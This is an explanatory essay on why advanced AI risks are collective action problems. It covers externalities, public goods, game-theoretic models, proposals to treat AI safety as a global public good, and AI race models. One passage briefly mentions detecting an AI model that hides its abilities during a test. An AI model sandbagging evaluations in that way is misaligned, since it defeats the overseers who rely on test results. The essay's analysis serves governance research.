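# Why risks from advanced AI are collective problems, and what follows for governance

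## What makes a risk collective

The risks from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) include accidents, deliberate misuse and the loss of human control over AI systems. Many of these risks are collective, meaning that the company or country that creates one either cannot remove it alone, because other actors help decide the outcome, or has too little reason to, because others suffer most of the harm. Economists and political scientists have long studied such problems in fisheries, trade, arms control, infectious disease and climate change, and much writing on AI governance borrows their concepts. The basic reason, according to the textbook chapter *Collective Action Problems* in the AI Safety Book, is that even if engineers made each AI system reliable, developers and nations pursuing their own interests could still produce results that none of them wants.

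### A cost that falls on others

Suppose a developer, meaning a company or state project that trains advanced AI models, is deciding whether to run one more safety test before a release. Skipping the test would save it $10 million but carry a 1% chance of an accident that does $5 billion of harm, so the expected harm is $50 million. The developer would bear a tenth of that harm, through lawsuits and lost customers, so its expected loss is $5 million. Skipping the test therefore leaves it $5 million ahead on average, while the world as a whole, including the developer, is $40 million worse off on average.

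The 45 that the developer leaves out is an externality, meaning a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the actor who decides. The developer need not be reckless or confused to skip the precaution, since skipping is in its interest even when it calculates correctly. If it had to pay for the other nine-tenths of the harm, it would choose differently, because it would then be weighing 50 against 10.

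An externality becomes a collective action problem when each actor, doing what is best for itself, helps bring about a result that all of them like less than one they could have reached together. Suppose that ten developers face this choice, and that the harm from any accident falls equally on all ten. Each still gains 5 by skipping the test, whatever the other nine do. But if all ten skip it, each saves 10 and bears a tenth of ten expected harms, or 50. Each is then 40 worse off than if all had run the test, so all ten would gain from a binding agreement to test.

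If nine-tenths of the harm instead falls on bystanders who build no AI, and each developer bears the rest of the harm it causes, all ten developers skip, each ends up 5 better off, and none has a reason to seek an agreement. Garrett Cullity makes the same distinction for climate change in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* (2025). Nations persist through time and will all lose from unrestricted emissions, so they share a collective action problem. Old and rich individuals alive today lose little because they pass most of the harm to younger and future people, which Cullity judges to be worse than a collective action problem. Developers who harm one another have a motive to negotiate, but those who harm only bystanders will change course only if someone else makes them.

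### Public goods and free riding

Many things that would reduce a shared risk are public goods. Economists call a good public if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can shut others out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from walking in its light. A global public good has both properties worldwide. Eradicating a disease is a clear example, and some writers count AI safety as one too.

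Sally would get the light even if only Bob paid for it, so she has reason to let him pay. Enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it is called free riding. If Bob reasons the same way, neither of them pays and the street stays dark.

The economist Mancur Olson wrote the first book-length study of the problem, *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), and argued that it grows worse as groups grow larger. David Hume had seen this two centuries earlier. He wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow because each knows the project will fail if he shirks, but that a thousand people will each look for an excuse to leave the work to the rest. Olson's remedy was to give contributors a private benefit, as when a trade union offers its members cheaper insurance. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, proved a version of Olson's claim for treaties but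 found no fixed group size above which full cooperation fails. For some problems three countries are too many to sustain it, while for others 200 can.

A state can make its people contribute to a public good by taxing, fining or conscripting them. Scott Barrett, the economist behind that proof, explains in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) that there is no world government to supply global public goods or compel countries to pay for them. Countries join treaties voluntarily, so a treaty has to make it in their interest to join and comply.

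### How efforts add up

Olson's argument about group size does not address how separate contributions combine, which can matter more than the number of contributors. Economists had usually assumed that contributions add together. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, analyzed what happens when they combine in other ways.

Suppose four countries put efforts of 9, 7, 5 and 2 into preventing some kind of accident. If safety depends on total effort, its level is 23. If an accident anywhere harms everyone and will start wherever precautions are thinnest, the level is 2, because the least careful country sets the level of safety for everyone. This is called a weakest-link problem. If one country can find a fix that all can use, the level is 9, because the most capable country can solve the problem for everyone. This is called a best-shot problem. An extra unit of effort from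 the most capable country raises safety in the total-effort and best-shot cases, but not in the weakest-link case.

Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* (2007) adds mutual restraint, a good that countries provide by *not* doing something. The examples and the last column below come from Barrett's full classification, as reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI.

| How efforts combine | Safety level from 9, 7, 5 and 2 | Whose extra effort helps | Barrett's examples | Is enforcement hard? |
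|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 23 | Anyone's | Slowing climate change | Yes |
| Weakest link | 2 | Only the country at 2 | Eradicating a disease, securing nuclear materials | Yes, unless coordination is enough |
| Best shot | 9 | Only the country at 9 | Deflecting an asteroid | Not normally |
| Mutual restraint | Depends on what countries refrain from | Whoever would otherwise break ranks | Not using or testing nuclear weapons | Yes |

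Restraint behaves like a total-effort problem when each breach does a little damage, and like a weakest-link problem when a single breach spoils everything. It also presupposes that countries agree on what is worth giving up. Anomaly (2009), reviewing *Why Cooperate?*, objects that Barrett treats bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as global public goods, although many people have no settled view of either practice or might want it. Anyone who thinks a proposed limit on AI would prevent more good than harm could make the same objection.

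Hirshleifer's main, counterintuitive result is that the shortfall in a public good is milder under weakest link than under total effort, and worse under best shot. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play all three versions and found the predicted order, with the least free riding under weakest link. Free riding is less attractive there because a party that does less than the others lowers the level of the good it receives itself.

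In the economist Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding*, each actor adds effort until another unit is no longer worth it to that actor. When success depends on total effort, *n* identical actors all stop there, although another unit would also benefit the *n* − 1 others. The group would do best to continue until another unit adds only 1/*n* as much to the chance of success. When success depends on the weakest link, raising the minimum effort by one unit takes one unit from every actor and benefits every actor. The effort and the benefit are both *n* times as large, so the best level for the group is the one each actor would choose anyway.

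That result holds only if the actors are identical. When their costs differ, the actor for whom care is most expensive sets the level, and each new actor may be even less willing to take care. Varian concludes that adding actors makes a system more reliable when reliability depends on total effort, and less reliable when it depends on the weakest link. Even identical actors can get stuck at too little effort. Any equal level of effort from zero up to the best one is stable, because no actor gains by being the only one to do more.

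Best-shot goods look easier to supply in Barrett's work than in Hirshleifer's because the two consider different kinds of good. If effort can take any value, the one contributor stops when more effort is no longer worthwhile to it, and the others add nothing, which leaves a shortfall. If the good must be supplied in full or not at all, and one country's benefit exceeds the entire cost, that country has reason to pay and no shortfall remains. Barrett notes that the United States was in this position with polio vaccines. For many tropical diseases, no rich country would benefit enough to pay for a vaccine alone, so these vaccines have had to wait for aid or joint funding.

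### Three games

Game theorists describe the choices behind these problems with small tables of payoffs. Three such tables matter here, and all of them can be illustrated with two people, Bob and Sally. Each values a local radio station at 100, and the station costs 150. If both contribute, they split the cost equally and gain 25 each. If only one contributes, that person pays the full 150. Each cell lists Bob's payoff first.

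| Prisoner's dilemma | Sally contributes | Sally does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob contributes** | 25, 25 | −50, 100 |
| **Bob does not** | 100, −50 | 0, 0 |

Whatever Sally does, Bob does better by keeping his money, and the same holds for her. So both keep their money and end with 0 each, though they could have had 25 each. "Neither contributes" is the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. The mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950. Steven Kuhn writes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* that they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row, and that Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners, each tempted to testify against the other.

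Promises do not help here, since each neighbour gains by breaking them, so cooperation has to be enforced. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that no third party can do this between countries, so they must punish one another. Two countries that share a lake can do so. Each cleans up only while the other does, and the threat to stop is believable because stopping would be in the injured country's interest. In a large group, the threat is less believable, because members who stop contributing in order to punish one defector also hurt themselves. When the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, for example, other countries carried on with it.

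In another version of the example, the efforts combine differently. The station needs two masts, one on each neighbour's land, at 75 each, and one mast alone is useless.

| Stag hunt | Sally builds | Sally does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob builds** | 25, 25 | −75, 0 |
| **Bob does not** | 0, −75 | 0, 0 |

The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. Bob wants to build if Sally does, but not otherwise, so "both build" and "neither builds" are both equilibria. He needs assurance that she will build, but nobody has to force him. With these figures, he should build only if he is more than 75% sure that she will. Inspection, visible first steps and a record of kept promises can all provide that assurance.

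The example becomes a game of chicken if there is again only one station and its price drops to 60, low enough that either neighbour would pay for it alone if there were no other way to get it.

| Chicken | Sally contributes | Sally does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob contributes** | 70, 70 | 40, 100 |
| **Bob does not** | 100, 40 | 0, 0 |

In the case of the cheap radio station, each neighbour would rather pay than go without, but would prefer that the other paid. This is a game of chicken, named after the version in which two drivers speed towards each other and crash if neither swerves. In both equilibria, one player yields and the other rides free, but there is a danger that neither will yield. The players need a way to settle who yields, such as a rule, taking turns or a payment to the one who does. Without one, the advantage goes to whoever first makes it obvious that they won't yield,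 which is dangerous to reward. Cullity counts chicken as a collective action problem but not as a free-rider problem. The radio station example suggests that the two are less distinct than that, since each neighbour hopes for a free ride.

It is often unclear which game countries are in. Barrett's test for disease eradication is whether the last country with the disease would gain by eliminating it. If it would, the problem is one of coordination, much like the stag hunt; if not, it is a prisoner's dilemma. Smallpox passed this test easily. Eradication took about $100 million of international spending and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Even with such favourable incentives, the campaign nearly failed, because some poor countries could not afford their part and rich ones gave little beyond what the World Health Organization required of them.

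Institutions can also change states' incentives. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with non-members and pays poorer members' extra costs, which made joining attractive once enough other countries had joined. Most real negotiations also involve more than one game. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, criticised treating the prisoner's dilemma as the whole problem of cooperation. James Fearon, in *Bargaining Enforcement and International Cooperation*, argues that states must first bargain over which of many possible agreements to adopt, with each preferring its own version, and then find a way to enforce it.

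### The actors and the features of AI risk

Three groups of actors matter for AI. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek in China, train frontier models, the most capable at a given time. The states that host these companies can license, fine or encourage them. Most other states only use the technology or suffer its effects, which puts them close to the position of the bystanders in the testing example. A host government can use ordinary law to enforce rules among its own developers and so end a prisoner's dilemma between them, but no authority can do this among the host governments. De Neufville and Baum (2021), in *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, review three kinds of remedy: government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community concerned. They expect that no single one will cover every case.

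People call AI risks collective because of five features. A risk can have one of these features without the others, and the feature a writer treats as most important strongly influences which game-theoretic model they use and which remedy they propose.

- Harm to outsiders: an accident or an act of misuse can injure people who had no say in building or releasing the model.
- Rivalry: a developer or state that slows down for safety may lose ground to one that does not, the situation that models of AI races describe.
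- Releases that nobody can recall: once people have downloaded the trained parameters of an open-weight model, its developer cannot take them back.
- Causes spread over many actors: a structural risk arises from the way many actors and systems interact, with no single accident or misuse as its cause.
- A disaster that would strike everyone: the actor that caused it would suffer too, and so would its rivals.

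## The view that AI safety is a global public good

Preventing a global AI disaster would benefit every country, including those that paid nothing to prevent it. Several groups of scientists and policy researchers therefore call AI safety a global public good. They expect companies and states to spend too little on it without an agreement to share the cost.

In September 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Venice for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, took part. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) says that loss of control or malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity, which "makes it necessary to recognize AI safety as a global public good". It asks states to cooperate on safety research, separately from their competition to build more capable AI, and to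 help set up global funds for this research that would grow to "a significant fraction" of the world's spending on AI research and development.

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, published in March 2025 by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, sets out the economic argument. A company pays the full cost of a safety measure but cannot charge everyone who benefits, so it does less than the world would want. Blomquist, Siegel and their colleagues come from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Beijing- and Singapore-based social enterprise Concordia AI, and several other institutions. They have reservations about treating AI safety as a global public good, and they raise most of the objections discussed below.

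Chinese scholars had used the phrase before the Venice meeting, in the working report *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, released in Shanghai in July 2024. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), from Fudan University, argues that great-power competition over chips, models and standards makes the supply of global public goods less efficient. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) calls on the leading AI powers and companies to share information and research "for the global public good". Casper and Mindermann were its lead writers, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed.

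These documents share contributors. Bengio took part in the Venice meeting and sits on the Singapore steering committee, and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI worked on both the March 2025 paper and the Singapore document. The documents' agreement is therefore weaker evidence of a broad consensus than the same number of independent statements would be.

### What the good is

People who call AI safety a global public good have different goods in mind. Blomquist and colleagues compared four statements from 2024. The Venice participants meant safety measures and ways of verifying them. The Manhattan Declaration, which 21 researchers and policy specialists signed that same month, referred to scientific knowledge of AI. The Chinese report referred to the capacity to govern AI, and a United Nations advisory body included all of these plus infrastructure. Whether each of these is a public good depends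 largely on whether anyone can be excluded from it.

"Safe systems" can mean either the use of a safe model or a world in which no AI system causes a disaster. The use of a safe model is what economists call a club good, because people can share it without using it up, but the provider can refuse it to people who don't pay or because of where they live. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) gives streaming services and toll roads as examples of club goods. Nobody can be excluded from a world without AI disasters, so it is a public good, and a global one if the disaster would have crossed borders. When a chatbot harms vulnerable users in one country, that country's regulator can often deal with it, and the resulting safety is mostly a national good.

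Many laboratories can use the same knowledge of risks without depleting it. If one discovers how to tell that a model is hiding its abilities during a test, others can use the method too, unless the discoverer keeps it secret. Blomquist and colleagues expect such secrecy to be temporary, because AI researchers have usually published their work openly. Secrecy is less likely to be temporary for findings about an unreleased model, since outsiders cannot repeat the work.

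The capacity to govern AI is partly a public good. Any government can copy another's rules for reporting accidents, but an inspector working in London cannot also work in Nairobi, and a state can reserve its testing laboratory for its own use. Other countries still benefit from a well-run regulator if it stops accidents that would have spread to them.

These differences affect who can be made to contribute. States that fund a joint testing laboratory can keep its services for members, which gives others a reason to join, much as Olson's trade union attracts members with cheap insurance. They cannot stop a free rider from benefiting when a disaster is avoided, but they can restrict its access to their markets. IDAIS suggests making market access conditional on meeting global safety standards.

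Some people also call AI itself a public good. The Chinese government's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Xinhua, 2025) describes AI as "an international public good that benefits mankind". The signatories of the Manhattan Declaration also wanted to foster AI as a global public good, according to GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a global public good*. Bengio's *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk* (2025) calls for the world to manage the most powerful AI as a global public good because its risks are global.

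An open-weight model, unlike one that people reach through a paid service, is nearly a public good in the economist's sense, because anyone can copy it and nobody can take it back. This also makes its misuse hard to stop. Casper and Mindermann estimate that open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier and warn that users can remove the models' safeguards fairly easily. Supplying more AI as a public good can therefore reduce safety, and a government that promises both AI and AI safety as public goods has to resolve the conflict between them.

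Creutzig and colleagues prefer to call AI a global commons, and would regulate the data, energy and computing power it consumes. In a commons, such as an ocean fishery, nobody can be shut out but each user leaves less for the rest. The remedy is to limit use, whereas a public good needs contributions. Electricity and chips do run short, but their owners can refuse to sell them, so the comparison with a fishery is also inexact.

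### Who would pay for a safety result

Suppose a safety result costs 1 to produce and is worth 0.3 to each of ten states. It is worth 3 to them together, but a state that paid for it alone would lose 0.7, so none does. If the ten split the cost equally, each would pay 0.1 and come out 0.2 ahead, but any one of them would do better by letting the other nine pay. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the same temptation and adds that actors who agree on a safety measure may still be unable to convince each other that they will carry it out.

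Four of the ten states would be enough to produce the result. Each would pay 0.25 for a benefit worth 0.3, a net gain of 0.05, whereas a group of three would have to pay 0.33 each, more than the benefit is worth. In a group of exactly four, no member can leave without ending the project, so each has a reason to stay. The six outsiders would each get 0.3 without paying, six times a member's net gain. The states' main difficulty would then be settling which four pay, which resembles a game of chicken more than a prisoner's dilemma.

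Suppose that one of the ten states is large and values the result at 1.5. It pays the entire cost of 1 and gains 0.5, and the other nine benefit for free. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member values the good enough to pay for it alone. A privileged group needs no treaty to get some of the good, but it may get too little. If a second result also cost 1 and were worth half as much to each state, it would be worth 2.1 to the ten together, but no state would pay for it because even the large one would value it at only 0.75.

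The United States and China are the obvious candidates to be that large state, since they host most of the leading developers and have much to lose. Blomquist and colleagues think a great power might supply safety while pursuing its own interests, for example by enforcing standards that suit it. They also warn that powers acting separately could intensify the race between them and lose some of what they had gained.

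A state's willingness to provide AI safety can change quickly, as it has in the United States. A 2023 executive order required companies building powerful models to share safety information with the government, and the next administration rescinded it. The United States and Britain have also renamed their AI safety institutes, which Yao takes as a sign that their attention has moved from guardrails to technical standards and international competition. These changes don't prove that the burden of providing safety outweighs its benefits to the United States, but they do mean that other countries cannot count on a provider whose commitment could end after an election.

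In a speech in Shanghai, transcribed in *Full text*, China's president, Xi Jinping (2026), said that China "is always committed to providing international public goods relating to AI". He promised developing countries 5,000 places in training programmes and seminars over five years, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. These are useful, but most are not public goods in the economist's sense, because a training place goes to one person and China chooses which countries receive the warning system.

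Chinese open-weight models come closer, and China has its own reasons to support them. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech, Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China writes that the models' popularity is an opportunity to make the world dependent on Chinese technology. A provider can be self-interested, as Olson's large member is when it provides the good for its own benefit, but the motive Schaefer describes is to supply AI rather than AI safety.

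Beijing appears to care more about AI safety than it did. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies notes in the same collection that Xi was not previously known to have mentioned loss of control over AI specifically. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group links the change to the progress of Chinese models, because a country that wants to lead must show that it shares other countries' concerns. So far China seems willing to provide cheap AI, but the evidence that it would pay for the world's safety consists mostly of speeches.

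### Sorting the tasks

"AI safety" covers many tasks, and efforts combine differently in each. The table adapts the classification of Blomquist and colleagues.

| Task | How efforts add up | What it needs from institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Research breakthroughs, such as a method of proving that a system will behave as specified | Best shot | Concentrated funding, and a way to spread the result |
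| Minimum standards wherever companies develop or deploy AI | Weakest link | Help for states that cannot meet them, pressure on states that will not |
| Shared testing and reporting of incidents | Total effort | Common methods, a division of labour, and a rule for splitting the cost |

Blomquist and colleagues classify the drafting of common standards as a total-effort problem, partly because developers might move to countries with looser rules. That danger seems to fit the weakest-link category better, because if developers can move freely, the country with the loosest rules sets the standard for everyone.

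For breakthroughs, the usual remedy is public money. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that companies do too little exploratory safety research because they must pay for it up front and much of the benefit goes to others. Besides grants, it proposes that a government could require AI companies to insure themselves through a mutual insurer, which they would own jointly and whose safety research they would all have to help fund. This depends on a government that can compel companies to join. The international funds that IDAIS proposes would instead rely on voluntary contributions, as would most proposed joint international safety projects.

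A breakthrough also does little good until developers adopt it. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents. For AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, they consider the science fairly mature and say that progress is mainly limited by a lack of standardisation, adoption and safeguards that users cannot easily remove. A best-shot problem can therefore become a weakest-link problem once somebody has found a solution. Funding research, the remedy the public-good label most readily suggests, would not be enough to address these harms.

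In testing, each additional tester finds a few more faults. Casper and Mindermann want safety tests in many languages, secure facilities where independent experts can examine models, and shared reports of serious incidents. But if one country stops contributing, the others still find almost as many faults, and that country still learns from their tests. Free riding is therefore more tempting than in a weakest-link problem.

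### Sharing safety work with a rival

The underprovision example leaves out that a safety result often also makes AI more capable, or can be used only by someone with very capable AI. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". Their example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which can help an overseer notice that a model is dangerous but can also help a developer build a more powerful one.

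Suppose the state above, which values a safety result at 1.5, gets 1.1 of that value from making its own AI safer and 0.4 from making its rival's AI safer. Publishing the result would also make the rival's AI more capable, which would reduce the first state's benefit by 0.6. If the state pays for the research and publishes the result, it ends up 0.1 worse off. If it pays and keeps the result secret, it ends up 0.1 better off. It will therefore do the research and hide the result, and its rival's AI will remain as dangerous as before.

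Casper and Mindermann reply that rivals can share some safety work, including certain risk evaluations, risk-management standards and verification methods, at "little to no competitive cost". For this work, they think the 0.6 in the example would be close to zero, so a developer gains from sharing even if it benefits only slightly from a safer rival. They compare AI developers to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on aviation safety.

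The comparison with aviation works better for companies than for states. Boeing and Airbus answer to regulators who can ground their aircraft, and neither expects the other to turn better safety methods into a military advantage. Their cooperation is good evidence that commercial rivals will share safety information under common rules, but much weaker evidence that the United States and China would do so without them.

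It is also hard to say in advance which work is harmless to share. Blomquist and colleagues list incident procedures, shutdown mechanisms and tools for detecting harmful content as separable from capabilities. They list alignment research (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), reliability improvements and ways to oversee very capable systems as entangled with capabilities. Evaluation appears on both lists, because some tests only measure safety while others require sophisticated AI reasoning. Negotiators would therefore have to assess methods individually and watch for "safety-washing", which means presenting capability research as safety work.

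Entanglement also has an advantage, because it gives developers a commercial reason to pay for safety research. According to Casper and Mindermann, doubts about reliability and security are a major reason why customers hesitate to adopt AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. A developer that solves these problems will sell more, though it also has a reason to keep its research private. Incident procedures bring in little revenue, so companies have less reason to develop them but also less reason to hide them. Public money is therefore most useful for separable work like this, which rivals can also most easily agree to share.

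But alignment research is on the entangled list. If avoiding the worst outcomes depends on solving alignment, states could share everything that is easy to share and still face the danger that led them to cooperate.

### Who should bear the cost

A few companies and the states that host them make the decisions that create most of the risk. Blomquist and colleagues worry that calling safety a global good could dilute the responsibility of these companies and states, because those best placed to act can easily neglect a duty that everyone shares.

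The previous section's example of a developer deciding whether to run a $10 million test shows the difficulty. The developer gained $5 million by skipping the test, while bystanders faced an expected loss of $45 million. Both sides would be better off if the bystanders gave the developer slightly more than $5 million to run the test, but the bystanders would then be paying a company not to endanger them. Public-good reasoning shows that the test is worth its cost, but not that the people it protects should pay for it. If the developer owes them safety, the developer should pay.

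The IDAIS participants in Venice did not propose to spread responsibility evenly. They would require developers of models above set capability thresholds to produce a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. Independent auditors would check the developers' claims. The shared funds would pay for research in addition to these requirements. Blomquist and colleagues also see merit in starting with national and regional rules, as countries did for nuclear power, aviation and food, because such rules make it clearer who must do what. The objection is a good reason to be careful with the slogan, but it does not defeat these proposals.

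The opposite worry is that companies will do less safety research if everyone expects them to give the results away. Grants would help, since a government that pays for the work can require its publication.

Countries that build no frontier models may also have to bear the burden of a problem they did not create. Climate negotiators faced the same complaint. Blomquist and colleagues quote an estimate that the poorest tenth of the world's people are responsible for less than 1% of carbon dioxide emissions. The UN climate convention addressed this complaint with the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which all countries share the duty to act but richer ones are expected to do more. Xi appealed to a similar grievance when he warned against "new historical injustice in AI".

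Under the Venice proposal, most poor countries would have few direct costs, because the heaviest requirements apply only to the most capable models. They could lose more through restrictions on the technology they use. Yao describes a Malaysian company, Skyvast Cloud, that runs AI infrastructure on Chinese chips and DeepSeek's open models. If states banned the release of open-weight models above a certain capability level, companies like Skyvast could lose access to later versions of the models they use, although they had done nothing to create the risk.

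Some people answer that safe AI will eventually make every country richer. Blomquist and colleagues do not think poorer governments can rely on this. Without a say in the rules now, they could miss the early benefits and the chance to influence later decisions. A firmer answer would be to compensate them, as the Montreal Protocol does by covering poorer members' extra costs.

The climate principle also needs adjusting to apply to AI. Slowing climate change depends on total effort, so one country can cut its emissions by less if another cuts by more. Where safety depends on the weakest link, extra care in California cannot make up for a missing safeguard somewhere else. Every country where the danger could arise therefore has to meet the same minimum standard, and only their shares of the cost can differ.

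## The view that competition is the root of the problem

A developer in a race may not only leave safety research to others but also drop precautions it would otherwise have taken, because they slow it down and a rival could overtake it. On this view, more public money for safety research will do little good as long as the rewards for arriving first are so large. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) applies this view to the United States and China. If both placed enormous value on being first to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, they would leave less time to work out how to control it, divert resources from safety research, and find it harder to cooperate on that research.

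### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

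A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. *e* can still be high between companies with no ill will toward each other if they are competing for a market that only one of them can have.

The value of *μ* determines how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds 1 to a team's score. If *μ* is 10, that rarely makes up for a lack of skill, but if *μ* is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes full precautions.

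Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this close to the state of AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams are then in the same position, so they choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, two things change:

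- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning gives it *s* on average and losing gives it *s*(1 − *e*), so winning is worth *se* more than losing. The expected gain is *εse*/*μ*.
- With probability 1/*n* it would have won anyway, and its AI is now more dangerous by *ε*. The expected loss is *ε*/*n*.

Teams cut safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss, which happens when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, or *s* = *μ*/(*en*). If *μ* is at least *en*, they take full precautions (*s* = 1).

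Suppose two teams, with *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, both start at a safety level of 0.8. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 adds 0.008 to its expected payoff through a better chance of winning and loses 0.005 through the added danger. Both teams therefore keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005. The risk of disaster is then 50%. Each team still wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had taken full precautions. Both would therefore gain from a binding agreement to be careful.

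### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability (private information) and for teams that know everyone's (public information).

With private information, a team of capability *x* chooses a level of precaution *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the fewest precautions because they seldom win, and so seldom suffer from their own carelessness, and because they have a lot to gain from a higher score.

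When information is public, the leader's choice of safety depends on its margin over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the second team can win only by choosing less than *s* − Δ. Winning is then worth at most *s* − Δ to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team therefore has no reason to try to win if *se* is no more than Δ. This lets the leader choose *s* = Δ/*e*, or full safety if its margin is at least *e*, but a leader that is barely ahead takes almost no precautions.

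Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster | Formula holds for *μ* up to |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − *μ*/(*en*) | *en* |
| Only its own | 1 − *μn*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | *en* − *e* + 1 |
| Everyone's | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | *e* |

Above those limits some teams reach full safety and the formulas change. The risk is then zero with no information and (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) with private information. With public information, (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) is added to the formula in the table. At maximum enmity, *e* = 1, the results include these:

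| | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *μ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *μ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *μ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

An example with two teams, *μ* = 2 and capabilities of 1.9 and 1.8 shows why information raises the risk. If neither team knows either capability, both take full precautions, a level of 1. If each knows only its own capability, the leader reasons that its rival is probably much weaker and chooses a precaution level of 0.95. If both capabilities are public, the leader knows its margin is only 0.1 and chooses a level of 0.1, so the risk of disaster is 90%.

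When the teams are far apart, public information makes the leader more cautious. A leader with a capability of 0.9 and a rival at 0.1 chooses a safety level of 0.45 under private information, but 0.8 if it can see how far behind the rival is. Public information is still riskier on average in this example because close races are fairly common, whereas under private information the winner is careless only if every team is weak.

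Whether private or public information is riskier also depends on enmity. With two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 56% under private information and 42% under public information. The risk with no information is never higher than with either. In all three cases the most capable team wins, as it would have if no team had cut corners.

### Luck, false alarms and transparency rules

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) added luck, so the higher score no longer always wins. In its main example, public information is more dangerous than private information only if a small lead (0.1) wins more than about 65% of the time. Below that rate, luck matters so much that a leader with a close rival gains too little from cutting corners, and public information makes the race safer.

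They illustrate the model with Cold War cases. The Soviet Union's public launch of Sputnik in 1957 made the United States speed up its own satellite programme, whereas South Africa hid its nuclear weapons programme and set off no race. In the race for long-range missiles, however, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missiles he did not have. The Americans believed they were behind and built quickly, and by 1961 they had 40 missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that several Manhattan Project scientists later believed that similarly wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had driven the hasty development of the atomic bomb.

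Emery-Xu and colleagues chose their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases are not evidence of how often openness helps. But the missile race and the atomic bomb show that developers can be mistaken about their rivals, which both models leave out. Teams in the models may lack information, but they always know the true range of possible capabilities. A developer that overestimates its rival may race when it has no real competitor, and accurate information would give it less reason to do so.

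The effect of transparency rules depends on what developers have to disclose. In these models, information about how close the rivals are is dangerous. Information about precautions can help, because a developer that can see its rival being careful has the assurance that players of a stag hunt need. On this account, a rule that makes companies publish their safety procedures is therefore easier to defend than one that makes them publish their progress in training.

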